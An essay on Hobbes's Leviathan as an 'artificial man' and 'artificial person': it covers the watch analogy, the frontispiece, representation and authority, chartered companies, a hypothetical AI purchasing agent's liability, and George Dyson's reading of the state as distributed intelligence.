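# Hobbes's Leviathan as an "artificial man" and its use in debates about AI

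## The "artificial man" in Hobbes's text and title page

*Leviathan* is a work of political philosophy by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), published in London in 1651. It asks why people need a state and what they owe to it. Hobbes opens the book by comparing living bodies to clockwork, and then calls the state an "Artificiall Man". The engraved title page shows a crowned giant whose body is made up of hundreds of small people. Writers on technology, including the historian George Dyson and the political theorist David Runciman, have used the passage and the picture to compare states and companies with artificial intelligence.

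Hobbes wrote the book in exile. He had gone to Paris in 1640, afraid of persecution for his supposed royalist sympathies, and stayed there through the English Civil War (1642–1651), in which supporters of the king and of Parliament fought for control of the country. For a time he taught mathematics to the Prince of Wales, the future Charles II. With the war in the background, Hobbes asks the reader to imagine people living with no common power over them. Each wants to stay alive and judges for himself what that requires. Nobody can count on anyone else to hold back, so even a peaceable person has reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this a state of war, by which he means a standing readiness to fight as much as the fighting itself. People plant and build little, because they cannot expect to keep the results.

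People leave this condition by making a covenant, a mutual promise. Each person tells every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, and authorises whatever that ruler does, on condition that the other does the same. Hobbes calls the ruler the sovereign, and the multitude united under him a commonwealth, his word for the state. The sovereign cannot break the covenant, because the subjects make it with one another and he promises them nothing.

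Hobbes writes that it is "as if" every man should say these words to every other, without claiming that any such meeting took place. In *Making Up and Making Real*, Brito Vieira reads that "as if" as marking a thought experiment with practical effects, because people who believe they have bound themselves to each other behave accordingly, and their behaviour keeps the state in existence. The state, which Hobbes is about to call a man, therefore lasts only as long as people keep acting as its parts.

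### From the watch to the state

In the first paragraph of the *Introduction*, Hobbes moves from clockwork to the state. He says that nature is the art by which God made and governs the world, and that human art imitates nature in many things and can even make an artificial animal. This claim rests on his definition of life as "but a motion of Limbs" that begins in some principal part within. If that is all life is, then automata, which he describes as "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles as doth a watch", have an artificial life. Hobbes puts this conclusion as a question, asking why we may not say so, which is hard to answer only for a reader who already accepts the definition. He gives no argument here against the view that life also requires growth or feeling.

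The definition makes more sense against Hobbes's materialism. He held that whatever exists is body, that an "incorporeal substance" is a contradiction in terms, and that bodies change only when other bodies move them. Perception is no exception. Outside things act on the sense organs, the organs react, and the reaction looks to us like an object out there. On this view a watch does not lack some extra ingredient that animals have. But "artificiall life" is also a smaller compliment than it sounds to a modern ear, because the test for it is movement from within and involves no thinking at all. (Hobbes has a separate account of reasoning, as a kind of calculation, and he does not bring it in here.)

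He then reverses the comparison and describes the animal as a machine. He asks, "For what is the Heart, but a Spring", and likens the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels, which move the whole body as its maker intended. Art, he says, "goes yet further" and imitates man himself. The result is the commonwealth, which is bigger and stronger than the natural man it is meant to protect. Hobbes goes through its parts one at a time.

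| In the commonwealth | In the artificial man | Hobbes's reason, where he gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Soul | It gives life and motion to the whole body |
| Magistrates and other officers of justice and government | Joints | |
| Reward and punishment | Nerves | They tie each joint and member to the seat of sovereignty and move it to do its duty |
| The wealth of all the members | Strength | |
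| *Salus populi*, the people's safety | Business | |
| Counsellors | Memory | They suggest to it whatever it needs to know |
| Equity and laws | Reason and will | |
| Concord | Health | |
| Sedition | Sickness | |
| Civil war | Death | |
| Pacts and covenants | The "Fiat", God's "Let us make man" | They first made the parts, set them together and united them |

Hobbes describes the human body as an engine, like a watch, before he compares the state to a human body. An ordinary "body politic" comparison instead takes the body as familiar and uses it to explain the state. His opening sentence also calls nature an art, so human beings are artefacts too, though with a different maker. "Artificial" therefore refers to who made a thing, and does not imply that the thing is a sham or that only natural things really live and move.

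The two halves of the paragraph match less closely than their similar rhythm suggests. Only joints and nerves appear in both, so a reader could infer that magistrates are the wheels of the state and punishments its strings, though Hobbes doesn't say so. The heart, which was the spring, has no counterpart in the commonwealth. Hobbes gives the commonwealth a soul instead, an odd word for a materialist, and immediately explains it by its function of giving life and motion. Memory, reason, will, health, sickness and death belong to a living man and have no equivalents in his short account of the watch. Everything on the commonwealth's side of the comparison is made up of people or arrangements among people. For example, its memory is its advisers, and its reason and will are its laws.

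Hobbes then lists the book's topics, beginning with the matter of the artificial man and its artificer, "both which is Man". People are both the makers and the material of the commonwealth, which is the largest difference between it and the machines, such as watches, that Hobbes mentions at the start of the paragraph.

### Whether the state is an automaton

Hobbes calls watches automata and the state an artificial man, but he does not write that the state is an automaton. Bhorat (2019), in *Automata in the Political Thought of Thomas Hobbes*, points out that *Leviathan* mentions automata only once, in the bracketed definition that includes the watch. Bhorat still reads Hobbes as claiming there that Leviathan is a type of automaton, and other scholars cited in the paper come close to this or go further. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote of the "mechanization" of the concept of the state,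 and the historian Minsoo Kang describes a great automaton made up of many small ones. These readings are inferences and need an argument to support them.

There is a fair case for reading Hobbes's commonwealth as a machine. With "Art goes yet further", he puts the state in the same series as the watch, as a more ambitious product of the same skill. He also uses similar words for the natural body and the commonwealth. In the first, strings and wheels give "motion to the whole Body", and in the second, sovereignty gives "life and motion to the whole body". By Bhorat's account, Hobbes's preface to his earlier book *De Cive* ("On the Citizen", 1642) tells the student of the commonwealth to examine separately the material, shape and motion of its parts, with a self-moving clock as the model. The state of nature looks very like such an exercise, since Hobbes removes the sovereign in thought and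 asks what the remaining parts would do.

Hobbes's 1651 definition of automata as engines that move themselves joins two ideas he had kept apart in his 1629 translation of the Greek historian Thucydides. There, a *mēkhanē* was an "engine", a lifeless device for attacking a wall, while *automaton* and related words described whatever happened by chance or "of its own accord", such as a fire that nobody had lit. Yet Hobbes did not believe that anything happens of its own accord. In a dispute over free will with the bishop John Bramhall, which he published in 1656, he explained that the Greeks and Romans had called motions spontaneous, or automata, when they could not see the cause, though there always was one. *De Corpore* ("On the Body"), his treatise on physics and first principles, makes the stricter claim that a body moves only when another moving body touches it. By that standard, even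 a watch does not move itself, since somebody has to wind it.

Bhorat concludes from this that, if nothing moves itself, something outside the sovereign must first set the sovereign in motion. He identifies this as the "Architect", a thinker like Hobbes whose doctrine shows people how to order a state. There is some evidence for this in Hobbes, who blames the internal collapse of commonwealths on men as their "Makers, and orderers", and warns that without a very able architect they will put up a building that barely outlasts them. But there is a plainer candidate in the *Introduction*, where the artificer is man and the act of making is the covenant. Bhorat's point about causes is a good one, but one can accept it without concluding that Hobbes sets the sovereign in motion.

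Another objection is that the artificial man is made of subjects and magistrates, who have opinions about the state, unlike the springs in a watch. The nerves of this body work on them through hope and fear, and a magistrate can refuse to act. Hobbes's list includes sedition and civil war because the parts sometimes break away. David Bates, one of the scholars Bhorat discusses, makes a similar objection, arguing that the human beings inside the machine keep it from ever becoming the full unity that the sovereign's will represents. Hobbes would probably have been less troubled by this than a modern reader. He thought that voluntary acts have necessary causes like everything else, so for him a frightened subject who obeys is also a body that something has moved.

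On balance, the inference is strong as an account of Hobbes's method but weaker as an account of what he thought the state is. He studies the commonwealth as one would study a clock, by its parts and their causes, but the text does not support the claim that he called the state an automaton.

### The title page

Hobbes knew of other automata besides watches. In the palace gardens at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris, the engineers Tommaso and Alessandro Francini had built water-powered moving figures of gods, men and animals. The English diarist John Evelyn described them in 1644, including Perseus rescuing Andromeda, and Hobbes was writing letters from the palace two years later. Bhorat notes that the Paris printmaker Abraham Bosse had engraved Francini's drawings of these works, with their pipes and grottoes, in 1625. Most scholars now credit Bosse with the title page of *Leviathan*. If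 they are right, the absence of machinery from that image cannot be explained by the artist's inexperience in drawing it.

The upper half of the page shows a crowned giant rising from behind hills above a walled town. More than three hundred small figures make up his trunk and arms. He holds a sword, for earthly power, and a crozier (a bishop's staff), for the power of the church. The Latin line above his head, *Non est potestas super terram quae comparetur ei* ("there is no power on earth to compare with him"), comes from the Book of Job, where it describes the monster Leviathan. Below, a column of small scenes runs down each side of the title. The Devon and Exeter Institution's *The frontispiece as a ‘threshold of interpretation’* pairs a castle with a church, a coronet with a mitre, and a battlefield with a church dispute that looks much like a court of law. The giant holds the emblems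 of both columns, in keeping with Hobbes's view that the church must be subject to the sovereign.

Library cataloguers are still cautious about who made the engraving. Those at Sir John Soane's Museum in London write that it is "sometimes attributed" to Bosse, and those at the Wellcome Collection call the engraver anonymous before mentioning the same attribution. Both cite Corbett and Lightbown's 1979 study of English title pages. The rival candidate was Wenceslaus Hollar, a Bohemian etcher who worked in London. In *Leviathan* (2020), a book about the image, the art historian Horst Bredekamp examines the case for each man and attributes the print to Bosse, in collaboration with Hobbes, on grounds of history and style. According to Bejan's *Hobbes and Hats* (2023), historians now agree on Bosse.

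It is harder to say how much of the design came from Hobbes. He lived near Bosse's workshop in the rue Harlay, and Columbia University Libraries' *Hobbes > Leviathan* recounts that he was still in Paris while Andrew Crooke printed the book in London and sent him proofs. Noel Malcolm thinks Hobbes may well have followed the engraver's work closely, and Quentin Skinner argues that he was effectively the author of the design. Bejan, who reports both views, grants that nobody can know the full extent of his part. She points out that most of the men inside the giant keep their hats on before their sovereign, which in 1651 was an insult or worse. Bosse took care to show inferiors with bare heads in his other pictures of royalty, and Bejan thinks it likelier that Hobbes asked for the change than that Bosse overlooked the custom. That is plausible, but the hats are thin evidence, and she allows that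 Bosse could have had purely visual reasons.

Two versions of the giant survive, and the small figures face different ways in them. In the printed version they stand with their backs to the reader and look up at the sovereign's face. In a pen drawing on the first page of the manuscript that Hobbes presented to Charles in 1651, they are bareheaded and stare outward with open mouths, in awe or fear. The image database Utpictura18 lists this manuscript among the British Library's Egerton manuscripts. Keith Brown argued in 1978 that the drawing suits Hobbes's theory better, and that an ignorant English artist had spoiled the design for the press. Bejan prefers Kinch Hoekstra's explanation that the drawing was for a would-be sovereign, who meets the gaze of his people, and the print was for subjects, who find themselves standing behind people like themselves. Hoekstra's explanation accounts for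 both versions without assuming that the artist made a mistake. It also fits better with Bejan's observation that a priest in the crowd kneels at the giant's elbow, as a servant of the sovereign should on Hobbes's view of the clergy.

The giant has no spring, string or wheel in either version, and the nearest thing to an engine on the printed page is the cannon in one of the lower scenes. His parts are people, some of whom can be told apart in the print by their clothes, including women in bonnets, a soldier in a helmet, and children. The parts listed in the *Introduction* are mostly offices, rules and resources, and subjects who hold no office appear there chiefly as owners of wealth or as people to keep safe. *A Bridge between Art and Philosophy* (Skinner, 2022) treats Hobbes's frontispieces as visual summaries of his arguments, with the moral that people who want security must submit to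 the protecting power of the state. The *Leviathan* frontispiece summarises the covenant well, showing many people become one under a ruler, but it omits the *Introduction*'s comparison with a watch.

A writer who likens the state to a machine can draw on Hobbes's words but not on the picture, which suits a comparison with a single large being made up of many people. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the giant's head is that of one man, with no small figures inside. The engraver added this head and its crown, although Hobbes's list of parts includes a soul but no head.

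## The artificial person: how a state or a company can act

The *Introduction* to *Leviathan* lists the parts of a state but does not explain how a state can act. People say that a state has declared war or owes money, but only particular people sign the declaration or spend the loan. Hobbes deals with this in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, using a theory of representation that he took from the theatre and the law and that does not rely on the comparison with springs and limbs.

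In this chapter, Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions other people consider either as his own or as representing someone else's. He calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person, and someone who speaks for another a "Feigned or Artificiall person". He traces the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, an actor's disguise or mask, and says that a person is the same as an actor, "both on the Stage and in common Conversation". A barrister is therefore an artificial person when he speaks for a client in court and a natural person when he speaks for himself at home. "Artificial" here refers to representing someone else, whereas in the *Introduction* it referred to human workmanship.

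For Hobbes, an author owns an actor's words and actions much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an action, and the actor holds it "by Commission, or Licence from him whose right it is". If a landowner commissions an agent to sell a field, the sale binds the landowner as if he had made it himself, but only within the terms of the commission. The buyer bears the risk if he does not find out what authority the agent has. If the agent only pretended to have authority, the bargain binds the agent alone.

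Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, finds a likely source in Roman law, which held the owners of ships and shops responsible for the captains and managers they appointed. He also considers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's objection that a master who orders a servant to give money to a stranger has not acted at all, since the servant acted for him. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must answer for the payment as if he had made it. This is enough for debts and contracts, but it means that "the state acted" is a statement about who is responsible and leaves open who carried out the act.

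### The bridge and the multitude

An author has to be able to give authority, and many things that people represent cannot give it. Hobbes's examples include a church, a hospital and a bridge.

| Represented | Who acts | Who gives the authority |
|---|---|---|
| A client who can speak for himself | An attorney | The client |
| A bridge | An overseer | Its owner or governor |
| A child or a madman | A guardian | Whoever has the right of governing him |
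| A heathen god | Officers whom the state appoints | The state |
| A multitude | One man or one assembly | Every member, individually |

Suppose the overseer of a bridge hires a mason to repair an arch. The bridge cannot authorise this, because lifeless things cannot be authors. The overseer's authority comes from the owner or governor and covers only the bridge's upkeep, so if he spends the money on a horse, he binds only himself. Hobbes does not say whether the owner pays the mason or the payment comes from money set aside for the bridge. His later book *De Homine* ("On Man", 1658) allows that an inanimate thing can own goods and act at law, which suggests that the bridge's own money could be used. Either way, a state must already exist, since for Hobbes ownership depends on civil law. He writes that nobody can personate such things "before there be some state of Civill Government".

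A multitude is a different case because its members can speak for themselves. They become one person when one man or one assembly represents them and each member consents. Hobbes says that "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes them one. If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for it. If seven members vote in favour and five against, the five opposing votes cancel five of the others, and the remaining two are the assembly's voice. Hobbes says that an assembly in which every member has a veto is not a representative, because it will often be mute when it most needs to decide.

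Hobbes had a political reason for insisting on this. Henry Parker and other supporters of Parliament argued that a king was greater than any one subject but less than the whole people, who had given him power on conditions. As Skinner explains, Hobbes answers that the people are not a single body until somebody represents them, so no such body could have set conditions beforehand. And because each subject is an author of what the sovereign does, a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice accuses himself. This harsh conclusion depends on the subjects having given authority "without stint", and chapter 16 allows that people who limit their representative's authority are responsible only for what they authorized.

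### What kind of person the state is

Once the multitude has authorised a sovereign, he may be acting in the name of the subjects or in the name of a separate entity, the state. Hobbes's wording supports both readings, and scholars have argued about which is right for more than twenty-five years.

Skinner thinks the sovereign represents the state. He starts from Hobbes's definition of an artificial person, which ends with a "he" that could mean either the representative or the one represented. Chapter 16 then uses the term for representatives, but Skinner holds that Hobbes later used it for the one represented, and cites *De Homine*, where a person is someone to whom words and actions are attributed. On that reading the state is an artificial person. Skinner calls it "purely artificial", his term for anything, such as a bridge, that people can represent but that cannot appoint its representative.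 He denies that the state is fictitious in the way Agamemnon is on a stage, because laws and wars really count as the state's own acts.

Skinner therefore needs someone with a right over the state, as an owner has over a bridge. He proposes that the multitude has dominion over the state because it brought the state into being, as a mother in the state of nature has dominion over her child. Hobbes writes about mothers in this way when discussing families, but Skinner extends the idea to the state.

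In a 2000 reply, Runciman kept the comparison with the bridge but rejected the label, since Hobbes never wrote "purely artificial person". Hobbes did write, just before mentioning the bridge, that few things are "uncapable of being represented by Fiction". According to Simendić's *Hobbes on Persona, Personation, and Representation* (2011), Runciman takes representation to be true when those represented can take responsibility for what is done, and fictitious when they cannot. The state cannot, so it is a person by fiction, and the members of the multitude take on that responsibility through their covenant. Skinner later adopted Runciman's term "person by fiction".

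On this view, the first state could never get started, because a person by fiction needs an owner or governor before anyone can represent it, and in Hobbes's account that requires a state. Runciman had noticed the problem himself in a 1997 book, which Simendić quotes, and concluded there that the state was not strictly a fictitious person in Hobbes's sense. Sean Fleming finds a second fault in *Reply to Critics*, which is that Runciman treats all persons as representatives but counts the state, which represents nobody, as a person. In *The two faces of personhood* (2021), Fleming answers that Hobbes uses "person" in two senses. An estate agent is a person as an actor, and her client is a person as the character she represents. He thinks the state is a person only as a character. Hobbes's statement in chapter 42 that a person is "he that is Represented, as often as hee is Represented" is good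 evidence for the double usage.

In *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes’s Definition of a Commonwealth*, Simendić (2018) rejects the question that Skinner and Runciman share. He points out that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man and an artificial God, but never to an artificial or fictitious person. On his reading, the "person of the state" is a role that the sovereign plays. The state also includes the flesh-and-blood people who accept him in that role, just as the *Introduction* gives man as the matter of the artificial man. In his thesis, Simendić adds an argument from the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668. Where the English text says that "he" may use everyone's strength for their common defence, the Latin pronoun is masculine, so it must refer to Leviathan rather than to the feminine noun *persona*. Simendić is right to keep the artificial man and the artificial person apart,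 but he has to explain away a sentence in chapter 17 where Hobbes seems to define the commonwealth as "One Person".

Olsthoorn (2021), in *Leviathan Inc.*, accepts that the commonwealth is one person but denies that this involves any fiction. He argues that Hobbes, from *Leviathan* onwards, uses "artificial person" for representatives. On his reading, the commonwealth becomes one person because a common representative, the sovereign, represents each member individually and with that member's authority. Chapter 16 strongly supports him. Hobbes calls the members of a multitude "many Authors", each giving authority "from himselfe in particular", and his account in that passage doesn't depend on an owner, a governor or an earlier law.

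Olsthoorn therefore has the best account of how a state begins. His view fits less well with Hobbes's remark that the covenant produces "more than Consent, or Concord", a real unity of everyone in one person, and with states that outlive their members. A king's debt can survive both the king and every subject who authorised him. We would naturally say that the state still owes it, and on Fleming's reading the debt can belong to the represented character. Hobbes relied on the right of succession to provide this continuity, which he called an "Artificiall Eternity". The two readings may be less opposed than their labels suggest, since a group could come into being in the way Olsthoorn describes and afterwards be treated in law as Fleming's character.

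### Companies inside the state

Hobbes applied the same scheme to companies, and he may have got it from them. He was a shareholder in the Virginia Company in the 1620s. In *The Elements of Law*, which he circulated in manuscript in 1640, he remarked that charters already declared a corporation to be "one person in law", but that nobody had noticed that a commonwealth was one too. Jessen argues in *The State of the Company* that trading companies perhaps helped Hobbes formulate his thoughts.

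Chapter 22 of *Leviathan* treats companies as one kind of "system", Hobbes's word for any number of people joined in one interest or business. He likens systems to the muscles of a body. A commonwealth is "Absolute, and Independent", while a company is subordinate and gets its powers from the sovereign's letters and the law. Whatever its representative does within those limits is the act of every member, but anything he does beyond them is his own act. Hobbes thinks merchants who trade together are best represented by an assembly of everyone who has put in money. If the assembly borrows from an outsider, each member who voted for the loan is liable for all of it, so he advises members who disagree to protest openly.

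It is less clear whether the shareholders or the state authorise a company's acts. Some scholars trace the authority back through the charter to the sovereign, and so to all the citizens. Mansell argues in *Who speaks for the corporation?* that the shareholders authorise the managers, even though the company is a legal person distinct from them. The Latin *Leviathan* helps his case. The English version says that a representative's lawful act is "the act of every one", and the Latin adds that this means everyone who makes up the body.

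On either view a company needs a permission that the state does not. Hobbes was also suspicious of companies. He thought a chartered trading company had a double monopoly, as sole buyer and sole seller, and could set prices at the expense of people at home and abroad. Chapter 22 compares corporations to muscles, but in chapter 29, on what weakens or dissolves a commonwealth, he complains that there are too many of them and calls them lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, "like wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man". Modern comparisons, including the one in Runciman's *The Handover*, often set states and companies side by side as two artificial agents. Hobbes saw that they were alike in structure, but he put the company inside the state and subject to it.

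### An AI agent that buys for a firm

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) applies the phrase "artificial person" to a mathematical proof whose title page lists "OpenAI" as its only author. The essay describes this author as a person composed of ten thousand small reasoners, each with its back to the reader, like the figures in the frontispiece of *Leviathan*. This works well as a redrawing of that picture, but Hobbes argues in Chapter 16 that a multitude becomes one person only when each member authorises the representative, and the small reasoners authorised nobody. In Hobbes's sense, the author of the proof is whoever must answer for it, whether or not they worked it out.

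An invented example shows how these roles might apply to an ordinary purchase. A printing firm lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, order paper for up to £5,000 at a time. The agent agrees to buy £4,000 worth from a supplier in the firm's name. The firm can act only through representatives. A manager set the agent to work, the directors authorised the manager, and on Mansell's reading the shareholders authorised the directors. On that reading the shareholders are the authors, and the firm has to pay. The agent is in the actor's position. It is more like the overseer, who does business for something else within limits, than like the bridge, which does no business.

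The agent stops resembling the overseer when it exceeds its limit. Suppose it orders £50,000 worth of paper. An overseer who did this would owe the money himself, since Hobbes says there is then "no Author but himselfe". The agent, like the bridge, has no money and cannot be an author. The firm never authorised the order, so Hobbes's rules leave the supplier with nobody to pursue. One solution is to treat the agent as the manager's tool, like a pen, rather than as an actor. The order is then the manager's own act, and the supplier can pursue the manager or, if the manager had authority for it, the firm. This seems the better reading while a person starts the agent and can stop it, but it becomes less convincing as the agent makes more of the choices.

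*Thomas Hobbes on Artificial Intelligence*, a blog essay, also concludes that an AI system can be an actor but never an author, arguing that it lacks independent consciousness, will, intention and moral responsibility. Hobbes's own test is narrower, and chapter 16 does not mention consciousness. He excludes children and madmen as authors because they lack the use of reason, and he lets them judge their guardians' acts once they have it. In chapter 14 he says that nobody can make a covenant with animals, because they do not understand speech and so cannot accept or transfer a right. A reader who thinks that an AI system can reason and understand speech would need another argument to deny that it can be an author, perhaps that it has no rights of its own to transfer.

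The law could also give the agent a fund to pay from. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations and proposes fitting the bundle to the problem, for instance by letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and face sanctions when no owner exists. The paper sets aside what an AI "truly is", much as Hobbes did in *De Homine* when he let the bridge own goods without having a mind. Hobbes's scheme would still require a human representative, authorized by the system's owner or governor, to manage the fund. If the system had no owner, the state would have to authorize the representative, as it did the priests of the heathen gods.

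## Dyson's reading: the state as a distributed intelligence

Under Hobbes's theory of persons, a bridge can own money and a state can wage war without having a mind. George Dyson makes a bolder claim about the state in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history of ideas about machine intelligence from Hobbes to the early internet. He writes that Leviathan was "a diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", more like the computer networks of the coming century than the separate, self-contained thinking machines that computer designers imagined in the twentieth. Runciman (2023) quotes this passage in *The Handover* and takes it to mean that the state is an artificial neural network, which combines people's thoughts into something greater than their sum.

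Mateosian (1997), in a review also titled *Darwin among the Machines*, summarises Dyson's reading of Hobbes. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Reasoning is computation.
2. Life and thought arise from the physical behaviour of parts, as a person arises from a heart, nerves and muscles.
3. People, their institutions and their machines are parts of a larger whole in the same way.
4. Together they therefore form a group intelligence of a higher order than any one person's.

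Parts can combine into something that floats or tells the time without thinking, so a reader needs a reason to believe that the state thinks. Dyson's reason is a general thesis, "All intelligence is collective", which Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quotes from the book. A brain is intelligent although no single neuron is. The philosopher Peter Suber lists the book's other examples as Leviathan, networks of human calculators, free markets and the evolution of many-celled organisms. His *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* calls the thesis plausible, but complains that Dyson states it in brief and sometimes oracular remarks at the ends of chapters, with little connection to the evidence in them. This is a particular problem for Leviathan, because it would be circular to use Leviathan as evidence for the thesis and then use the thesis to conclude that Leviathan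 is intelligent.

*Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life* (Dyson 1997), a set of excerpts from Dyson's book, describes evolution experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran in 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Barricelli filled a closed loop of 512 cells with random numbers, which he got by drawing playing cards. Under his rules, a number could reproduce only when other, different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that survived together, crossed with one another and repaired themselves after he removed digits at random. He later argued that a whole species solves problems as a "collective intelligence mechanism". He thought this could be true even though each birth or death takes no intelligence, just as an animal can be intelligent although its individual neurons are not.

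Barricelli's reply removes one objection to group intelligence, but it does not show that any particular group is intelligent. Dyson also changes the test for intelligence. The case for Hobbes as a forerunner depends on calculation, but Dyson writes that "Efficient search is what intelligence is all about", and a species can search in this sense without anybody doing a calculation.

### What Hobbes predicted

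Dyson went further in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a 2009 article for the magazine *Make*. He wrote that Hobbes predicted the era of digital computation, and that *Leviathan* suggested an artificial intelligence would come to fill the gap between God's intelligence and ours. Hobbes made no such prediction in the passages Dyson relies on. He compared reasoning to arithmetic to explain how people think, and by the artificial life of watches he meant only that they move from within. Hobbes did place the commonwealth between God and man, calling it a "Mortall God", but he did so because of its power rather than its intelligence, and the line from the Book of Job on the title page is also about power.

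In his talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2000), Dyson described himself as a historian who looks for people who "predicted the present". This is a good way to find forgotten ideas, but it tends to make resemblances look like predictions. The biologist Lynn Margulis liked the same looseness in Dyson's book. In *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998), she wrote that the book is so compelling because he makes no attempt to "separate the fables from the facts".

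Dyson also adds machines to Hobbes's account of the state. He says in the article that the commonwealth gets its substance partly from "the ingenuity of its machines", but Hobbes's list of parts includes no machines, unless they count as part of the members' wealth. Dyson is closer to Hobbes when he insists that the system needs people. He told Salon that the internet "wouldn't function for a minute" without everyone sitting at their desks, and Hobbes similarly describes people as the matter of the artificial man.

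Dyson also claims in his article that Hobbes escaped a death sentence for heresy only through his friendship with Charles II, who gave him a small pension and protected him. This is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the king. Even if Dyson is right, it doesn't show that anyone in the seventeenth century found a thinking machine in *Leviathan*. Hobbes had given churchmen other reasons to be angry, by calling an incorporeal substance a contradiction and by putting the church under the sovereign.

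### Reckoning with words

The claim that reasoning is computation has much better support. In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, *Of Reason, and Science*, Hobbes writes that a man who reasons only adds parts into a total or subtracts one total from another. He applies this to much more than numbers. Geometers add lines and angles. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration. For example, someone who knows that the law binds every subject, and that Anne is a subject, can add the two statements and conclude that the law binds Anne. Lawyers add laws to facts to find what is right and wrong in people's actions. Hobbes says that reason is "nothing but Reckoning" of the consequences of general names that people have agreed on.

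Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, calls this the earliest expression of the computational view of thought, on which artificial intelligence research later built. (He gives the line as "Reasoning is but reckoning", a paraphrase.) He thinks several old puzzles kept the idea from catching on for three hundred years. One was how anything could follow rules of reason without a little person inside who understood the rules and applied them. Computers offered an answer. Haugeland defines a computer as an automatic formal system, a device that moves tokens about according to rules, like a chess set that plays by itself. The meaning of the tokens doesn't affect which moves the rules allow. In his account, meaning enters separately, when someone interprets the tokens.

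Hobbes could not have separated the two so neatly. He thinks reckoning must start from definitions, and he compares people who skip them to someone doing accounts without knowing the value of the words one, two and three. If they reach a false general conclusion, he calls it an absurdity because he thinks their words have no meaning.

Dascal, in *Hobbes's Challenge*, makes a related complaint that introductions to cognitive science credit Hobbes with the computational theory of mind but overlook that his symbols were the words of ordinary language. For Hobbes, a person uses the same names as marks when reckoning alone and as signs when explaining the result to others. This role for words troubled his contemporaries. Descartes and Arnauld asked how a Frenchman and an Englishman could have the same thought if people think in words, and critics feared that truth would become as arbitrary as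 vocabulary. Dascal still credits Hobbes with the theory, so he is correcting Haugeland's kind of history rather than rejecting it. Hobbes also says we can reckon without words about particular things, as when we see a dark cloud and expect rain, but he denies that children have reason until they can speak.

Dyson could have used this to support his reading, because if reasoning needs words, and words need agreement, then nobody reasons entirely alone. But in chapter 5 each person still does his own reasoning, even if society supplies the words. Hobbes adds that the reason of many men does not make a conclusion certain, "no more than an account is therefore well cast up" because a great many people approved it. When people disagree over an account, he says, they must agree to accept the judgement of one arbitrator, or else come to blows or leave the matter undecided.

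### Whether the state has a reason of its own

Runciman likes Dyson's idea but thinks it does not fit Hobbes. He objects that Hobbes never says the state has an intelligence of its own or describes it as a thinking machine. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state can move, as a watch can, but neither can think. The state is stronger than we are because many people act together, but Runciman considers it "no smarter than the rest of us". He adds that Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, since crowds riot and parliaments encourage posturing, and that Hobbes meant the state to work even with a fool in charge. Chapter 5 supports some of this, since Hobbes complains there about men who show off their reading in the councils of the commonwealth and care more about their reputation for wit than about the business at hand.

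However, Runciman goes too far in saying that Hobbes never gives the state an intelligence. His quotation from the *Introduction* stops just before the list of parts, where Hobbes gives the artificial man a memory and "an artificiall Reason and Will". Hobbes uses this idea again in an argument about law, which relies on it more heavily. The passage in the *Introduction* alone could be dismissed as a figure of speech, and Hobbes would have to allow that objection, because chapter 5 names metaphor as a cause of absurd conclusions and bars it from reckoning.

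The argument comes in chapter 26, *Of Civill Lawes*. Lawyers agreed that law could never be against reason, and Hobbes asks whose reason they meant. The English judge Sir Edward Coke had called it an artificial perfection of reason, which lawyers acquire by long study, observation and experience. Hobbes answers that long study can reinforce mistakes, and that people who study equally hard still disagree. Law, he says, comes from "the Reason of this our Artificiall Man the Common-wealth, and his Command".

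So the state does have reason, but the passage is even less helpful to Dyson than to Runciman. Dyson thinks intelligence arises from "the accumulation of random bits of wisdom". The learning that generations of judges build up case by case would be a good example, and it is much like the kind of reason Coke was defending. Hobbes introduces the reason of the artificial man to deny that such learning makes law. He argues that judges left to their own wisdom would contradict one another, whereas the commonwealth is one person in its representative, and the reason that made a law can also interpret or change it.

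Most of the chapter treats this reason as the sovereign's. Hobbes says that the commonwealth has no "capacity to doe any thing, but by the Representative", and he takes its will to be that of the monarch or sovereign assembly. A judge must follow the reason that moved his sovereign to make the law; otherwise his sentence is his own and unjust. An old custom has the force of law only because the sovereign's silence counts as consent.

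Yet the sovereign's reason in this chapter belongs to his office and can differ from the opinions of the man who holds it. A king who has never heard of a village custom can consent to it by saying nothing, so Hobbes credits him with a will that he may never have formed. A judge without written instructions must presume that his sovereign's reason is equity, whatever the king privately thinks about the case. The difference comes from what judges and subjects must presume about the king, and Hobbes describes no process by which their minds combine to produce the sovereign's reason. It is like the reason of the arbitrator in chapter 5, which stands for right reason because the parties have agreed that it will. "Artificial" reason in this sense is reason that people have agreed to treat as final, and it has no connection with computing.

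A sovereign assembly comes closest to fitting Dyson's reading, because a series of majority votes could produce a body of law that no single member would have written. Hobbes allows for such assemblies but does not say that they make wiser laws, and he denies that wisdom gives anyone the power to make law. He says that if a sovereign parliament summoned any number of wise men from the countries under it, nobody would believe that they had become legislators.

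### A proof by ten thousand agents

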